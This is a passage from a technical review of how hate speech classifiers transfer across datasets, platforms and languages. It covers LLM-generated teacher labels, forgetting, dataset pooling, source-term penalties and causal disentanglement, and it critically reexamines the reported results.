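The teacher's confident labels were wrong for 7.3% of posts on Davidson, 24.2% on HatEval and 35.2% on HateXplain. On HateXplain, 99% of the errors were false alarms. This may be partly because the label mapping put HateXplain posts with one vote for hate and no majority in the harmless class. BERT can learn from human labels which posts count as hateful in a given dataset, which may be why those labels helped even after training on a good teacher's labels.

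The gains disappeared on HatEval's official test set, whose labels are inconsistent with those of the training set. The one hybrid tested there scored 0.657 and 0.683 after 2,000 labels, while the teacher alone scored 0.763. BERT had probably adapted to features of the training set that the test set lacked. Forums also change over time, so a moderator should test an adapted detector on posts written after the labelled ones.

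How many human labels a moderator needs depends on the teacher model. With OLMo-7B, an open model about as accurate as Llama 3, the range was again 200 to 800. The much weaker OLMo-1B got 41% of its confident labels wrong, and 2,000 human labels alone did as well as the hybrid with random selection. Current language models are far stronger than any of these teachers, so they would probably leave fewer mistakes for people to correct, except where a community's rules differ from how the model labels hate.

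### What adaptation costs elsewhere

Fine-tuning a detector on a new community can worsen its performance on the old one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned their OLID detector on 500 MLMA posts in one language and tested it again on OLID, where it had scored 0.795. It scored 0.655 after fine-tuning on Arabic posts, 0.530 after French and 0.435 after English. The English score is the mean of three runs with different random samples, which scored 0.248, 0.371 and 0.686.

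Training on old and new posts together avoided most of the damage. Three versions of this lost between 0.032 and 0.041 on OLID. One of them, experience replay, continued training on all the available MLMA posts plus OLID posts equal to 30% of their number. It gained 0.271 on French and 0.425 on Arabic, about as much as fine-tuning on 500 posts, although it used far more labels. Replay is useful when one detector has to serve many forums. A moderator with one forum can ignore forgetting, and a company with many forums can avoid it by keeping a separate copy of the detector for each.

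The choice of posts can matter more when there are very few labels. Ren, Zhao and Wang fine-tuned their Chinese detector on 320 "hard" comments that it had misclassified. Half were false alarms and half were offensive comments it had missed. Average F1 over the four platforms rose from 0.438 to 0.540. Training on 320 random comments lowered it to 0.372, and they attribute the drop to overfitting.

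Finding hard comments takes extra labeling, because an annotator has to label a comment to know whether the detector got it wrong. At the error rates on Weibo, an annotator would have to read about 310 comments to find 50 false alarms and 50 misses, so the comparison with 320 random comments doesn't hold labeling effort equal. Much of the gain in F1 also came from flagging more comments. On Xiaohongshu, the final detector's F1 rose from 0.216 to 0.473, while its balanced accuracy rose only from 0.53 to 0.60.

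### Pooling datasets

A developer without target labels can train on many sources, hoping that the quirks of each will matter less. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* compared training on a pool of 58,213 tweets with training on a small random sample of the pool and on a single dataset of the same size as the sample. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over the test splits of 12 datasets, and on a new set of tweets from 2022 about International Women's Day and the day against homophobia.

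| Model | Tweets in sample | 12 datasets: full pool | 12 datasets: sample | 12 datasets: single | New tweets: full pool | New tweets: sample | New tweets: single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 5,290 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 58.3 | 61.0 | 69.2 | 58.6 |
| TimeLMs-21 | 1,146 | 70.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 63.7 | 70.6 | 59.3 |
| RoBERTa | 1,146 | 69.7 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 56.2 | 78.3 | 53.8 |
| BERT | 2,098 | 67.9 | 61.4 | 57.2 | 50.7 | 60.9 | 50.7 |

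The full pool scored highest on the 12 datasets, but it contained training posts from all of them, so those scores do not measure transfer. On the new tweets, the small sample beat the full pool with all four models, by between 7 and 22 points. Variety helped there, while more tweets from the same collections hurt, perhaps because the models learned details specific to those collections. One new test set built around two dates is too little evidence to establish this.

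Edman and colleagues found a similar effect across languages. Training their model on all their English data lowered its scores on text in other languages, while training it on only 1,000 examples per dataset left them about the same. Across 17 English tasks, training on the other datasets raised the average score on an unseen dataset from 50.4, with an instruction alone, to 56.4, but training on target data helped more.

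Performance fell on six of the 17 tasks after training on the other datasets. Three of the six involve classifying whether a text is aimed at anyone in particular. The share of targeted texts is 51% in HatEval, 85% in HASOC19 and 88% in OffensEval20. On HASOC19, the score for this task fell from 63.4 to 44.0. If a mismatch in class balance caused the drop, correcting for prevalence would recover some of it without retraining.

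Pooling training data across languages helps only some languages. When Bokaei and colleagues merged all 14 training sets, Spanish gained 5 points and German 4, but Persian and Malay lost 16 each and Bengali lost 13. Merging only languages that had transferred well to each other raised 12 of the 14 scores and lowered none. Bokaei and colleagues report an average gain of 5.62 points, but the gains in their table average 2.9 and none is above 6. They also chose the groups using these languages' transfer scores, so the result may not hold for a language outside the study.

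### Penalising the source's own words

A developer who has unlabelled target posts can use them to find the words that a detector should rely on less. In *Domain Classification-based Source-specific Term Penalization for Domain Adaptation in Hate-speech Detection*, Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022) trained a logistic regression to tell source posts from target posts, the same step that proxy A-distance requires. Its largest weights identify words typical of the source. After each pass through the training data, they listed the words that most influenced the hate detector's predictions and kept those that were also typical of the source. For the Waseem dataset, these included "football", "commentary" and "sexist".

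In the next pass, they added a penalty for relying on those words:

total loss = classification loss + λ × (φ₁² + φ₂² + … + φₙ²)

Here φ is the influence of one listed word on the verdict, n is the number of listed words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes the detector rely on other evidence, such as the rest of the sentence. The table compares this method with penalising a fixed list of words, mostly names of identity groups, and with adversarial training, which pushes a model towards embeddings that do not reveal whether a post came from the source or the target. The baseline is BERT after extra training on the target's unlabelled text.

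| Source → target | Baseline | Source words penalised | Fixed list penalised | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval → DynaHate | 56.6 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 56.6 |
| DynaHate → HatEval | 66.2 | 66.4 | 66.5 | 53.9 |
| HatEval → Waseem | 70.0 | 72.2 | 70.3 | 68.8 |
| Waseem → HatEval | 50.9 | 52.9 | 51.2 | 50.7 |
| DynaHate → Waseem | 61.4 | 63.6 | 70.3 | 48.3 |
| Waseem → DynaHate | 43.5 | 48.8 | 42.7 | 53.0 |
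| Mean macro-F1 | 58.1 | 60.5 | 59.9 | 55.2 |

Penalising source words helped on every transfer, but by only 2.4 points on average. Nearly all of the fixed list's gain came from one transfer. Adversarial training lowered the average, as did two other methods that Bose and colleagues borrowed from sentiment analysis. Adversarial training can fail when the two datasets have different proportions of hateful posts. About 27% of Waseem and 54% of DynaHate is hateful, so forcing their embeddings to overlap completely would place some hateful DynaHate posts among harmless Waseem posts.

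Bose and colleagues also used validation sets of about 1,000 labelled target posts to choose among models and settings. When Shubeli and colleagues trained directly on 1,000 labelled target posts, mean AUC rose from 0.672 to 0.852. The datasets and metrics differ, but a moderator with 1,000 labelled posts would probably gain much more by training on them than by using them to tune a penalty.

Dropping whole posts from the training data is a cruder way to remove a source's peculiarities. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) describes a detector trained on Wikipedia comments. Leaving out harmless comments on Wikipedia-specific topics raised its accuracy on abusive tweets in the Founta dataset from 0.94 to 0.96 without lowering its score on Wikipedia.

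### Causal representation learning

Causal methods start from an assumption about how a post is written and try to classify it using only the part that makes it hateful. *Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection* (2023) splits a post's embedding into a part that depends on the platform and a part that does not. CADET, by Zhao and colleagues, separates four parts: the writer's motivation, the target of the post, its style, and its context, such as the platform. CADET passes only the motivation part to the hate speech classifier. During training, it also switches the style part between explicit and implicit and penalises the model if the prediction changes.

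The table gives F1 for BERT and CADET. Zhao and colleagues call their metric macro-F1, but it equals the F1 for hateful posts in nearly every row of their results.

| Dataset | Explicit → implicit: BERT | Explicit → implicit: CADET | Implicit → explicit: BERT | Implicit → explicit: CADET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| IHC | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| AbuseEval | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
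| DynaHate | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

CADET's gains range from 0.01 to 0.42. The largest was on AbuseEval, where BERT trained on explicit hate flagged nearly every post, with a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.14. A different threshold might have fixed much of this, and ROC AUC would show whether BERT had ranked the posts badly.

Two other details make the gains hard to trust. ShieldGemma, a ready-made moderation model that needs no training on these datasets, has identical scores in both directions on three of the four datasets. That would be very unlikely if one test contained implicit hate and the other explicit hate. In the tests that removed parts of the training penalty, removing one part lowered F1 from 0.99 to 0.90, but removing that part and four others lowered it only to 0.94, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

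Zhao and colleagues also tested a change of style more directly by having GPT-4 rewrite 1,000 explicitly hateful tweets as implicit ones. People kept the 375 rewrites that preserved the meaning. CADET scored 0.76 on these, compared with 0.68 for the best earlier causal method and 0.56 for HateBERT. Because intent and target stay the same, this design isolates style better than comparing different posts does. However, they mention only hateful tweets, and a detector can score well on such a set by flagging everything. Adding harmless tweets rewritten by the same model would show whether CADET wrongly flags ordinary sarcasm.
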